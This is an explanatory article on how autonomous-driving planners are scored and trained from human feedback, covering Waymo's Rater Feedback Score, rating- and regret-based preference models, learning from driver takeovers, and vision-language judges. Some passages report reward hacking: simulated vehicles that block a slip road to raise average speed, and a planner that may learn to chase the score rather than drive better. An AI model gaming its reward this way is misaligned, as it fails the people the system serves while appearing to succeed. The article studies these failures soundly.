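Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for the public challenge that uses the score, says the region is long because depth is hard to judge from camera images. Being 4 metres out also matters more at walking pace than at 50 km/h, so the distances shrink for slow cars. With v for the rated path's initial speed in metres per second, the formula multiplies them by:

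scale = 0.5 if v is below 1.4

scale = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4) if v is between 1.4 and 11

scale = 1 if v is 11 or more

Next, divide the plan's sideways distance from the rated path by the sideways limit, do the same for the distance ahead or behind, and call the larger result d. The plan is inside the trust region if d is 1 or less. Its score from that path is:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

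Inside the region the exponent is 0, so the plan gets the full rating. Outside it, every increase of 1 in d divides the score by ten. According to Xu and colleagues, the RFS is the average of the highest scores from the three rated paths at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose a rated path starts at 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h. The scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8 / 9.6 = 0.75, so the region extends 3 metres ahead and behind at 3 seconds, and 5.4 metres at 5 seconds. Raters gave this path 8. A system's plan is inside the region at 3 seconds, but by 5 seconds it is 8.1 metres ahead of the rated path, or 1.5 times the limit. If the other two rated paths are too far away to matter:

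score at 3 seconds = 8

score at 5 seconds = 8 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.53

RFS = (8 + 2.53) / 2 = 5.26

The challenge page describes the last steps differently. Its method uses the rating of the closest path instead of the highest score, and gives plans outside the trust regions a floor score of 4. If that floor applies at each time separately, the 2.53 becomes 4 and the plan scores 6. Two developers following different Waymo descriptions could therefore report different scores for the same plan.

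### What the distance rule ignores

Small differences in position can matter a great deal, but all plans inside the trust region get the same score. Suppose raters gave 10 to a path that passes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare. At 40 km/h, a plan that runs a metre closer at 3 seconds is still inside the region, so it also scores 10, even though it leaves the cyclist only 20 centimetres.

The score also doesn't depend on how the car reaches its positions at 3 and 5 seconds. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² for one second and regains its speed over the next, it ends up 3 metres behind where it would have been. The limit at that speed is about 3.8 metres at 3 seconds, so the plan loses no points. A rater who saw the same manoeuvre would probably take off a point for needless braking.

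Because of the floor, a plan that copies a path rated 0 gets 4, the same as a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated paths. The floor helps the sensible plan, which would otherwise score close to 0, but a developer who sees a 4 can't tell whether the plan was dangerous or just different from the rated paths. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, raters had scored staying in the lane and changing lanes, and a model that drove fast through the space between those paths received a 4.

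### Testing the score

Xu and colleagues checked whether the RFS rises when a model improves. They started with a simple planner based on Gemini, which scored 7.14 on an internal set of difficult scenes. The score rose to 7.22 after training on the new dataset, then to 7.30 with more camera views, and to 7.39 when the model also generated several plans for each scene. The scores rose in the expected order, but by only 0.25 points in total. The researchers also assumed that each change improved the driving, and did not ask raters to compare the models' plans.

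In a supplement to the 2026 conference version, Xu and colleagues added a more demanding test. They had a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and automatically scored the results on collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar measures. The RFS identified the same best path as these measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for displacement error.

This is better evidence, because the other traffic could respond. But the car followed paths that people had already rated, each at the centre of its own trust region. The experiment therefore mostly tested the raters' judgement, not whether the formula correctly scores a plan several metres from a rated path. The results were also measured with another automatic score rather than human judgement.

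### Training on the score itself

Once people have rated a scene, software can compute the RFS for any plan in it, so a developer can also use the score as a training reward. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poutine* with a vision-language model that writes its planned path as text. They first trained it to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes. They then had it generate groups of eight plans for 479 rated frames and trained it to favor plans that scored above their group's average. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

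The model's score on Waymo's hidden test scenes rose from 7.91 to 7.99, which put it first in the 2025 challenge. The model had not trained on those scenes, so it must have learned something that applies beyond the 479 frames. In a separate run, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the frames, and the score also rose on the other 63.

The gain may have come from the model learning to react sooner, as raters would want, or just learning to aim for positions where a high-scoring trust region is likely to be. In the second case, nothing the score ignores would have improved, such as smoothness between the two checks. The test can't separate these explanations because it uses the same formula as the training. Raters could tell them apart by comparing plans from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

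Xu and colleagues argue that Poutine outscored AutoVLA because of the choice of reward. AutoVLA is a similar model that scored 7.56 after its developers used GRPO with displacement error as the reward. But Poutine had already reached 7.91 before this stage, so about 0.35 of the 0.43 points between them came from something else. The models also learned from different data. A fair test would train one model twice, changing only the reward.

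Other changes have produced larger gains than Poutine's 0.08 points. *NTR* (2026) describes a planner that compresses camera images into a short summary before it plans. Training the planner to keep more detail in the summary raised its hidden-test score from 7.71 to 8.00. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports a score of 7.86, well above AutoVLA's, without reinforcement learning.

On the validation scenes, the recorded driving of Waymo's cars scored 8.13, and Poutine scored 8.12 before it trained on the RFS. Poutine's five-second plans were therefore about as close to well-rated paths as the recorded driving was, but the test was open-loop, so it doesn't show that the model could drive as well.

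### The latest scores

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published hidden-test score. The system uses Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes its reasoning before planning a path. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged and added a small controller that sets how strongly the written reasoning influences the path. They trained the controller on 120 rated validation frames and used another 358 to choose the best version.

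The table combines results that Seo and Joa list with those in *NTR*. An ensemble combines several models.

| System | RFS on hidden test | Displacement error over 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with the controller | 8.135 | Not listed |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 | Not listed |
| NTR (ensemble) | 8.046 | 2.64 m |
| RAP (ensemble) | 8.043 | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m |
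| HMVLM | 7.737 | 3.07 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.96 m |
| Waymo's baseline | 7.528 | 3.02 m |

The best systems do well on both measures, but Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two across 19 submissions. FROST-Drive, for example, has the largest displacement error in the table but scores higher than three systems with smaller errors. In the challenge, Waymo measures displacement from the highest-rated path, so a plan can score well despite a large error if it follows another path that raters also liked, or if it runs several metres ahead of the best path but stays within a long trust region.

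Xu and colleagues conclude that displacement error is not enough and that the RFS is needed. The first claim follows from the objections to a single reference path. But a poor metric would also be weakly related to displacement error, so the scatter alone is no evidence for the RFS.

The gaps near the top of the table are small, and the published scores have no margins of error. If the difference between two systems' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 across the hidden test's 1,505 scenes, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.04. In that case, the 0.056-point gap between first and second place could easily be due to chance.

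Scores differ much more between scenario types. The NTR ensemble scores 8.82 in construction zones and 7.92 around cyclists. Waymo averages the scores for 11 scenario types with equal weight, so a system can offset poor driving around cyclists with good driving in construction zones.

### Whether raters agree

The rubric and the raters' training should help with consistency, but neither the 2025 paper nor the supplement reports how often two raters gave the same path the same score. Neither reports how many people scored each path.

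Raters could disagree even with fixed deductions. One may see a pause at a junction as sensible caution, while another takes off a point for hesitation. If such errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 1 point, they would shift an average over 1,505 scenes by only about 0.03. Errors that all raters share would not average out. If their training led every rater to favour early braking, a system that learned from the scores would brake early too, and would score higher on the hidden test for doing so.

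Waymo could check this with modest effort by having a second person score the validation set without seeing the original ratings. The set contains 479 scenes with three rated paths each, or 1,437 paths in total.

### Learning a reward from ratings

The RFS works only in scenes where people have already rated some paths. A reward model that learns from ratings can also score behaviour in new scenes. White and colleagues developed a general method for this, called rating-based reinforcement learning.

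A rater watches one clip and puts it in one of several classes, such as "bad", "acceptable" or "good". With only two classes, the task is close to the yes-or-no question that Sun and colleagues asked about human drivers. The reward model predicts a reward for each step, adds these up over the clip, and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

The method then has to decide where "bad" ends and "acceptable" begins. It puts the boundaries where they give each class as many clips as the rater did. If a rater called three of ten clips bad, four acceptable and three good, one boundary lies halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest totals, and the other halfway between the seventh and eighth. With R for a clip's rescaled total, and Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ for the boundaries of class i:

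P(class i) ∝ exp(−k × (R − Bᵢ) × (R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose two boundaries R lies between, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k sets how consistent the rater is assumed to be. Suppose the boundaries are at 0.3 and 0.7, k is 30, and a clip has a total of 0.6. The predicted probabilities are about 89% for "acceptable", 11% for "good" and less than 1% for "bad". Training adjusts the rewards to make the rater's actual answers more likely, using the same kind of cross-entropy loss as for comparisons.

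The boundaries follow the rater's own proportions, so the method can adapt to someone who is strict throughout. But it can't adapt to someone who becomes stricter halfway through, because one set of boundaries covers all the answers.

### Effort and consistency

White and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise comparisons in a study of 20 people who taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, with a break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the ratings had only two classes.

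Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, partly because each comparison involves two clips. Counted by clips, they got through about 17 a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. They found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

The robots that learned from ratings did at least as well as those that learned from comparisons. In the running task, the averages were similar, and ratings did consistently better only among the three most successful participants for each method. That is weak evidence, because choosing participants by their results leaves out the cases in which a method failed. For the backflip, the researchers judged the results themselves and preferred the one learned from ratings.

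With two classes, a rating can carry at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between two clips. The study therefore didn't test the main advantage of a finer scale, which is that each rating can carry more information. One of the researchers tried scales with two to eight classes on the running task, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to give each class a clear meaning when there are too many. Waymo's scale runs from 0 to 10, but its raters count faults rather than deciding what a 7 means, which may make a longer scale manageable.

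None of this shows whether people score clips as consistently as they compare them. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor White and colleagues measured consistency, and White and colleagues warn that ratings may drift as people tire or lose attention. The evidence on effort may not apply to driving, because checking a five-second path for five kinds of fault takes far more thought than deciding whether a simulated robot is running well.

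Ratings have another drawback for ordinary driving. If 95 of 100 clips are rated good, the reward model learns little about which of the 95 is best, because the method isn't designed to separate clips in the same class. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and then refining the reward with comparisons. A developer could have raters first reject unacceptable clips, then compare only those that pass.

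## What short clips leave out, and feedback gathered over a whole trip

A clip can pass every check and still end with the car in a bad position. For example, a car in a lane that is about to end might speed past a queue of traffic in the next lane. If the clip stops before the lane ends, the rater sees only good progress and has to guess whether anyone will let the car merge.

### Consequences after the cut

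The usual way of learning from comparisons adds up the rewards within each clip, a total called the partial return, and ignores what follows. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) instead propose the regret preference model, in which people prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Regret here describes a single clip, unlike a learner's cumulative regret.

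The model needs a value for each state, meaning the total reward that the best possible driver could still earn from there. If every action has a predictable result:

regret = value at start − (partial return + value at end)

For example, two clips might both start from a state worth 100. In clip A the car rushes to the end of the lane, and in clip B it slows down and merges early.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
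| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | 30 | 15 |
| Value at end | 20 | 85 |
| Sum of the two | 50 | 100 |
| Regret | 50 | 0 |

Partial return favours A by 15 points, while regret favours B by 50. If raters choose B and the reward model assumes partial return, training can fit their choice only by raising the reward for something in clip B, such as driving slowly. The car might then learn to drive slowly on an empty road too.

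In a starker example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. Another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return scores the first car higher because it subtracts points for the scrape but doesn't count a crash that happens after the clip ends.

When chance affects the result, the full definition of regret compares each action with the best one available, so luck doesn't count. A driver who crosses a blind junction at full speed and meets nobody still has high regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) also considers a model called change in expected return, which scores how things turned out and so gives that driver credit for luck. A rater watching a recording usually sees the outcome, so the developer has to tell raters whether to judge the decision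 or the result.

### What people's choices show

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people playing a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. They taught the participants what each event was worth in dollars, then asked them to compare pairs of segments, usually three moves long. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

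On choices held back for testing, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that the partial return model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 54% and the regret model about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret therefore described people better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

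The researchers also fitted a model with a separate weight for each part of the formula. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the weight was 0.94 on the value at the end and −0.53 on the value at the start. In the regret model, these would be 1 and −1. People cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what happened on the way, but only partly allowed for where it had started. If raters judge driving the same way, they will still mark a car down somewhat for starting in a dangerous position, even if it escapes as well as possible.

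The participants could see the whole map, so they could work out what would probably happen next. Someone watching a few seconds of traffic has much less information, and the van experiment doesn't show how well that person would foresee the consequences.

Partial return also failed in a way that matters for trip times when all the segments had the same length. In a first batch of 1,437 such choices, the reward learned with partial return produced a policy far worse than moving at random, while the reward learned with regret produced one close to optimal. For example, suppose each move should lose 1 point, but the learned reward is 2 points too high for every move. Both totals in a pair rise equally, so the predicted choices stay the same, but each move now gains 1 point and the van scores highest by never arriving. Knox and colleagues fixed this by adding pairs in which a segment ended early.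 Both models then led to near-optimal policies given enough choices, although regret did so more often with smaller samples.

A developer who shows only driving clips of equal length could face the same problem, because the comparisons might not show whether a longer trip is worse.

### Longer clips and better-trained raters

A longer clip includes more of the consequences, so it should reduce the difference between partial return and regret. Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1 to 20 moves in 30 randomly generated grid worlds. Each preference model used a formula to label pairs of clips, then learned from its own labels. The table gives the average rank correlation between clip length and how often learning succeeded, where 1 means that longer was always better.

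| Preference model | Answers without noise | Answers with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.47 |

Longer segments clearly improved the partial return model but made little practical difference to the regret model, even where the correlation was statistically significant. At 20 moves, the two models performed about equally well with noiseless answers. This fits the idea that a short clip does little harm if the rater correctly judges the car's situation at the end. But the regret formula used the exact value of every ending and wasn't affected by fatigue, so developers can't use these results to decide how long a driving clip should be for a human rater.

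A developer can also try to make raters' answers match the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways: showing people each segment's calculated partial return or regret, training them to follow one of the models, and changing only the wording of the question. The first two brought people's answers close to either model. Changing the question had a smaller effect, significant only for some models in some settings.

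Showing the calculation is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate regret would already have the reward function. Training is more practical, but it may not carry over to new tasks. Trained participants who were asked to apply what they had learned to a new task did not follow one of the models at all, possibly because the process was too tiring. Raters trained on motorway merges might therefore need more training for city junctions.

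The wording of the question still matters. Christiano and colleagues told raters to ignore how a situation arose, which is reasonable if the aim is to judge only what happens in the clip. A driving developer could ask which car is in a better position at the end or which driver made better decisions, and a rater might answer these questions differently for the same pair of clips.

### The case for comparing whole trajectories

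In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare whole trajectories instead of short segments. They argue in an appendix that labels based on the partial return of short segments don't match human judgement, and that calculating regret takes too much computation in their more realistic tasks. But if actions have predictable results and two trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state, the starting and ending values cancel out, so the difference in total reward equals the difference in regret.

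This is a good argument for choosing whole trajectories when a formula supplies the labels, as it did in the researchers' experiments, but it is weaker for human raters, who have to watch and remember everything. The researchers also accept that one answer about a whole trajectory makes it harder to tell which actions mattered, and they suspect this caused some of the noise in their results.

Two real drives also rarely end in equivalent states. Both cars may reach the same address, but one may arrive ten minutes later with an annoyed passenger. The reward has to include those differences for the values to cancel out.

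### Recorded traffic that does not react

Longer clips create a new problem if raters judge planned paths open-loop. The recorded traffic does not react to the planned path, so a longer clip gives it more time to diverge from what real drivers would have done.

Suppose a plan has the car merge 20 metres in front of a vehicle travelling 3 m/s faster. A real driver would probably slow down, but the recorded vehicle keeps its speed, so the gap shrinks to 5 metres after five seconds and disappears after 6.7 seconds. A rater who watches five seconds sees a near miss, and one who watches ten sees a collision, although possibly neither would have happened on the road.

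The recording can also make a bad plan look good. If the driver behind originally braked to let the car in, the gap stays open in the playback even for a plan that hesitates. On a real road, that driver might have stopped waiting and closed the gap.

A longer clip therefore shows more consequences but makes them less believable. Xu and colleagues' test of the Rater Feedback Score in reactive traffic suggests the distortion may be small over five seconds, provided the simulated drivers react as people would.

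### Faults that build up slowly

Some faults are hard to see in a single clip because each instance is small. A two-second pause at a junction may look like sensible caution, but forty such pauses add 80 seconds to the trip and probably irritate the passenger and the drivers behind.

Suppose each pause lowers a clip's total reward by 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would prefer an otherwise identical clip without the pause only 52.5% of the time, and the developer would need about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish that preference from chance. Forty pauses would lower a whole trip's reward by 4 points, so a rater who could compare two otherwise identical trips would prefer the one without the pauses 98% of the time.

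Scoring clips one at a time may not capture the annoyance of repeated pauses over a trip. If raters give full marks to a clip with one short pause, a trip made up of forty such clips also gets full marks when the scores are added up. And if the fortieth pause annoys a passenger more than the first, its effect depends on the earlier pauses as well as the clip itself, which violates the assumption that rewards add up.

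A poor route is even harder to see in a short clip, because a well-executed left turn looks the same whether or not the car should have turned left. To judge the route, the rater needs to know the destination, the alternatives and the traffic on each. Discomfort can also build up over a trip. A passenger may not mind ten seconds of gentle swaying but feel sick after twenty minutes of it, and a contractor watching a video won't feel the swaying at all.

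A developer could give raters some of this context, for example by showing the route and noting that the car has already paused eight times. But someone would first have to suspect that the pauses were a problem and count them.

### Faults that are too rare to see

Other faults are obvious when they happen but rarely happen. Suppose one in every 1,000 random 20-second clips contains a particular fault. It then occurs about once every 5.6 hours of driving. By the same arithmetic as for discarded clips, a rater would have to watch about 3,000 random clips, or 16.6 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

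1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 2,995

Even a three-hour drive, which contains 540 such clips, has only a 42% chance of including the fault. Choosing clips by rules or disagreement can find the fault sooner, but it introduces selection bias that makes the fault's frequency hard to estimate.

Measuring an improvement takes much longer than finding one example of a fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version halves the fault rate, the developer would need about 47,000 random clips from each version, or roughly 260 hours of viewing per version. These figures assume independent clips and raters who never miss the fault.

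A fleet of a thousand cars, each driving eight hours a day, would produce this fault about 1,440 times a day. The people inside could identify many of these cases without anyone having to watch a recording.

### What a takeover means

Drivers supervising an automated system can take over at any point in a trip, and the car can record when they took over and what they did instead. Li Auto has already used takeovers to find examples of different driving styles. But a takeover doesn't always mean the system made a mistake.

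Researchers at Porsche and three universities studied a production system that controls a car's speed using map data. Their paper, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), cites an earlier road study of the system in which drivers recorded why they intervened. The most common reason was personal preference when no other traffic was involved, such as wanting to take a curve faster or slow down later for a new speed limit. Drivers who made more of these optional interventions were less satisfied. They also intervened consistently at particular places, but not at every similar place.

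The record of a takeover isn't a perfect demonstration either. Drivers tend to react late and then overcorrect. Schwager and colleagues' method therefore extends the driver's intervention backwards along the road. For each position in the intervention:

new position = old position − 0.5 × (end of intervention − old position)

If a driver presses the accelerator between 100 and 140 metres along a road, the method adjusts the intervention to start at 80 metres and still end at 140. It limits this shift to three seconds of driving and reduces it near sharp bends. It then averages the adjusted speeds with the car's planned speeds and smooths the result. If the car planned to drive at 50 km/h and the driver chose 60, the car would plan to drive at about 55 on the next trip. If the driver chose 60 again, it would plan for about 57.5 on the trip after that.

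The researchers compared this system with the original one in a driving simulator, using 43 regular users of driver assistance recruited internally. Satisfaction rose significantly and interventions became significantly less frequent. This is evidence that a system can learn preferences from takeovers. But the method learns a speed for each place on one route, so it can't guide the car on a new road. The study also left out situations the system wasn't designed to handle, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a preference. On public roads, the developer would first have to separate preferences from necessary corrections.

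### How a system learns from takeovers

To generalize from a takeover, a system has to learn which actions people reject in which situations. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without a hand-written reward. A person supervises a simulated car and holds a button to take control. During the takeover, the system stores both the person's action and the one the car would have taken.

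The system learns a function Q, which assigns a value to each action in each state, and trains the car to choose actions with high values. For every moment of a takeover, training pushes the value of the person's action toward 1 and the value of the car's action toward −1:

takeover loss = (Q(s, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, car's action) + 1)²

This affects only the states in which someone took over. A second loss spreads the values to earlier actions, including those from periods without a takeover:

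propagation loss = (Q(s, action taken) − γ × highest Q in the next state)²

The constant γ is slightly below 1. If it is 0.99, an action ten steps before a state worth 1 gets a value of about 0.90. The car can therefore learn to prefer actions that lead to situations where it can predict what a person would do.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use a reward of −1 for the car's rejected actions, because the car never carries them out and there is no record of what would have followed. That leaves only a reward of 1 for the person's actions, which the car can collect by driving so badly that the person keeps taking over. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that a policy trained this way learned nothing useful.

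They tested proxy value propagation in several simulators. The table shows results from MetaDrive, where the car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic. The success rates come from separate test roads, where nobody supervised the car.

| Training method | Steps of driving | Share driven by a person | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 37% | 85.7% |
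| The same without propagation | 40,500 | 34% | 22.0% |
| Imitation that gives extra weight to takeovers | 45,000 | 79% | 46.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward (TD3) | 1,000,000 | None | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from spreading the values. The car also crashed about 77 times during training, compared with about 1,740 times under TD3. But the person drove more than a third of the time, which is far more work than occasionally correcting a nearly finished system. The researchers repeated some of the human experiments only a few times and reported the best version saved during each run, so the exact margins are uncertain.

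Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get more from each takeover by predicting what the car would have done next. Their system shows the supervisor the car's predicted path for the next second. If the supervisor intervenes, the system assumes that they would prefer their action to the car's in the current state and in the next few predicted states. One takeover thus produces several pairwise comparisons. For each predicted state s, the loss is:

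preference loss = −log σ(β × [log π(person's action | s) − log π(car's action | s)])

Here σ is the sigmoid, π is the probability that the policy chooses an action, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The system also learns to imitate the person's actions directly.

With human supervisors, this method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation, and people drove for 2,900 steps instead of 4,900. Another experiment used a trained neural network as the supervisor, which helps separate the effect of the extra comparisons from the effect of the display. In that experiment, the success rate was 81% with the full method and 42% when the system only imitated the supervisor.

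Four predicted states worked best in the driving task, covering only 0.4 seconds at ten steps per second. With fewer, the system learns too little about the danger ahead, but with more, the supervisor's original action may no longer be appropriate for the later states. For example, steering left avoids a parked car now but could lead into oncoming traffic a second later.

Takeovers can happen anywhere in a trip, but these methods still connect them to short stretches of behaviour. If a driver loses patience after twenty hesitations and presses the accelerator, the system records a correction to the last one but doesn't learn that the first nineteen contributed to the driver's annoyance. All the results for these two methods also come from simulation, where a late takeover can't hurt anyone.

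### What it means when nobody takes over

Peng and colleagues treat the car's driving as consistent with the supervisor's preferences when the supervisor doesn't take over. This assumption is reasonable for serious faults if the supervisor is paying attention, but people don't correct everything they dislike.

*RLIF* (2023) represents this with a threshold. The simulated expert may intervene when the car's action is worse than their own by more than a certain amount, so a lower threshold lets the expert correct slighter faults. Even above the threshold, the expert intervenes only with some probability. The paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently, and it also tests its method with a person supervising a robot.

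The table applies the same idea to 10,000 moments of driving, with invented numbers.

| Type of moment | Number | Chance of a takeover | Moments without a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious fault | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Minor fault | 1,000 | 5% | 950 |
| No fault | 8,990 | 0% | 8,990 |

Serious faults occur in one in 1,000 moments overall, but in only about one in 10,000 of the moments without a takeover. The rate of minor faults hardly changes, falling from 10% to 9.6%. The lack of a takeover is therefore good evidence that the car committed no serious fault, but almost no evidence that it drove well.

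The absence of a takeover is weak evidence that the car drove well, especially if the supervisor has stopped paying attention, which becomes more likely during a long trip. The supervisor may also trust the car too much, or not know how to improve on what it did. *MILE* (2025) points out that earlier methods use the absence of a takeover as feedback without modelling why the supervisor chose not to intervene, and proposes a model of that choice.

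When a driver takes over, the developer can't see what the car would have done. It might have braked half a second later. A simulator can continue the scene without the takeover, but the result depends on how realistically the other road users react. Once a car operates without a driver, takeovers no longer provide feedback.

### Passenger ratings and trip-level counts

Passengers can rate a trip without being able to control the car. Their ratings can reflect the route, repeated pauses and the car's motion, all of which contractors struggle to judge from clips. Memory still affects these ratings, and so may the price, the wait for the car or a bad day at work. Passengers also can't report a near miss that happened while they were looking at a phone, and other road users, such as a cyclist the car cut off, don't rate the trip.

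These ratings work best for comparing versions of the driving system. If the developer assigns trips to two versions at random, differences in traffic and passengers tend to even out. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, the developer would need about 4,000 rated trips per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 stars. A large fleet could collect those in a reasonable time, but the result wouldn't show what passengers disliked. If only very pleased or very angry passengers respond, the ratings may not represent the other passengers.

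Trip-level measurements can help find the cause. A developer could record how often each car pauses without an obstacle, how hard it brakes, how many turns it misses and how much longer it takes than expected. Forty extra short pauses would then show up as a clear difference between two versions, even if raters accept each pause on its own. The developer would need to adjust for the route, since a city trip naturally has more stops than a motorway trip.

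A measure can mislead when it becomes the goal of training. In a traffic simulation that Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill use, automated vehicles earn reward for raising the average speed of all vehicles. They learn to block a motorway slip road, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast but stops other drivers from joining it. Average commute time, which the designers really care about, gets worse. A clip of the motorway would show traffic flowing smoothly, and a clip of a car stopped on the slip road might seem to show a driver waiting for a gap.

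The researchers' method keeps the original reward and learns a correction:

new reward = original reward + learned correction

The method compares trajectories from the policy trained on the current reward with trajectories from a reference policy, which in this task imitates a few examples of ordinary driving. If the comparison contradicts the original reward, training mainly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour, because the method assumes that designers accidentally reward bad behaviour more often than they fail to reward good behaviour. The method relies less on this assumption as training continues, so it can also correct other mistakes.

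Across tests that included traffic control, correcting an existing reward took fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. A developer could start with a reward based on trip-level counts and ask people to compare trips in which the car scored well but drove strangely. However, the published experiments used simulated answers, and the traffic trajectories lasted only 300 steps. People would still have to notice the blocked slip road and understand why it mattered.

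## Automated judges trained on human labels

Developers can't pay people to watch every clip, so they use human labels to train an automated judge that can score far more driving. Three such judges use a vision-language model (VLM). In Gen-Drive, the VLM labels pairs of simulated futures for a separate reward model. In DriveCritic, it picks the better of two paths. In DriveJudge, it selects which fixed rules suit the scene, and ordinary code computes the score. Of the three, only DriveJudge was trained on a large set of human verdicts.

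### Labelling pairs for a reward model

Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-Drive*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o do labelling that would otherwise have needed people. Their process has four steps:

1. A generative model produces 32 five-second futures for a scene, each with a different plan for the car and reactions from other road users.
2. Software pairs up the futures, measures how much the plans differ, and checks for collisions and leaving the road.
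3. If these checks can't settle a pair, GPT-4o receives a camera image, an overhead view of each future and both lists of planned positions. It picks the better one or calls a tie, then explains its answer.
4. A separate reward model learns from the results, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

The process produced 250,000 comparisons, 50 in each of 5,000 scenes. One person would need about 1,800 hours to make that many at 26 seconds per pair, the speed at which people compared the robot-arm videos.

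The researchers tested the reward model in closed-loop simulation, although the other traffic did not react to the car. When the reward model chose among 16 generated futures, the planning score rose from 0.826 to 0.851. Using a rule-based score to choose instead lowered it to 0.809. GPT-4o's labels therefore seem to have helped, but Huang and colleagues don't report how often they matched human choices. In the example they print, GPT-4o chose a plan partly because it had larger changes in speed and direction, which a passenger might dislike.

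### Choosing between two paths

For DriveCritic, Song and colleagues trained an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to compare two four-second paths. The model receives camera images, an overhead map of each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and the EPDMS scores for lane keeping and progress.

The 1,166 human labels all went into the test set, so the researchers used 4,564 other pairs for training. In 2,626 of these, one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress, and the researchers assumed that the human driver's path was better. The other 1,938 pairs differed only in progress, and GPT-5 labelled them using instructions based on the human annotator's guidelines. With those instructions, GPT-5 reached 82% accuracy against the annotator's own labels.

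The vision-language model (VLM) first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-5 had written for 1,100 pairs after seeing the correct answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing correctly and using the right format. Its test accuracy rose from 48.0% to 64.5% after the first stage and to 76.0% after the second. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy was 46.4%.

However, the annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78.2%, so a judge that always chose that path would beat DriveCritic. DriveCritic isn't told which path is the human's, but it may have partly learned to recognise human-looking paths, since more than half its training labels automatically favoured them.

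The order of the paths also affects DriveCritic's choice. When the researchers swapped them, it chose differently in 18.2% of pairs. Its accuracy was about 76% in either order, so it was right both times in only about 67% of pairs. A developer could ask in both orders and send the pairs with conflicting answers to people. DriveCritic would be right on about 82% of the remaining pairs.

### Choosing which rules apply

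DriveJudge relies more heavily on human labels. It uses the yes-or-no verdicts described earlier, which annotators gave on human driving that had scored badly. Sun and colleagues drew this driving from over 300,000 20-second clips. Annotators labelled 10,732 segments and gave a short reason for each verdict. The researchers then cut the segments into 33,577 two-second windows, about 15.3% of which showed unreasonable driving. There are fewer independent judgements than windows, because each segment produced about three windows on average.

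The VLM sees four frames from a window, each with a camera image, an overhead map and the car's path over the next four seconds. It marks each of seven rules as "Useful" or "Questionable" for that scene, without judging whether the car broke them. Code then computes the score. With s for a rule's score, w for its weight, and g equal to 1 for a useful rule and 0 for a questionable one:

score = product of (g × s + 1 − g) over the penalty rules × Σ(g × w × s) / Σ(g × w) over the quality rules

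A questionable penalty rule contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. A questionable quality rule drops out of the average.

In a hypothetical scoring of the earlier example of a truck stopped in the road, the plan that passes the truck fails lane keeping and gets ½ for driving direction, while the plan that stays in the lane achieves 70% of the reference progress. Both plans pass every other check. The scoring uses the EPDMS weights, with a single comfort check.

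| Plan | All seven rules | Without lane keeping and direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the truck | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Stay in the lane | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Dropping two rules reverses the ranking, and a developer can see exactly which ones made the difference.

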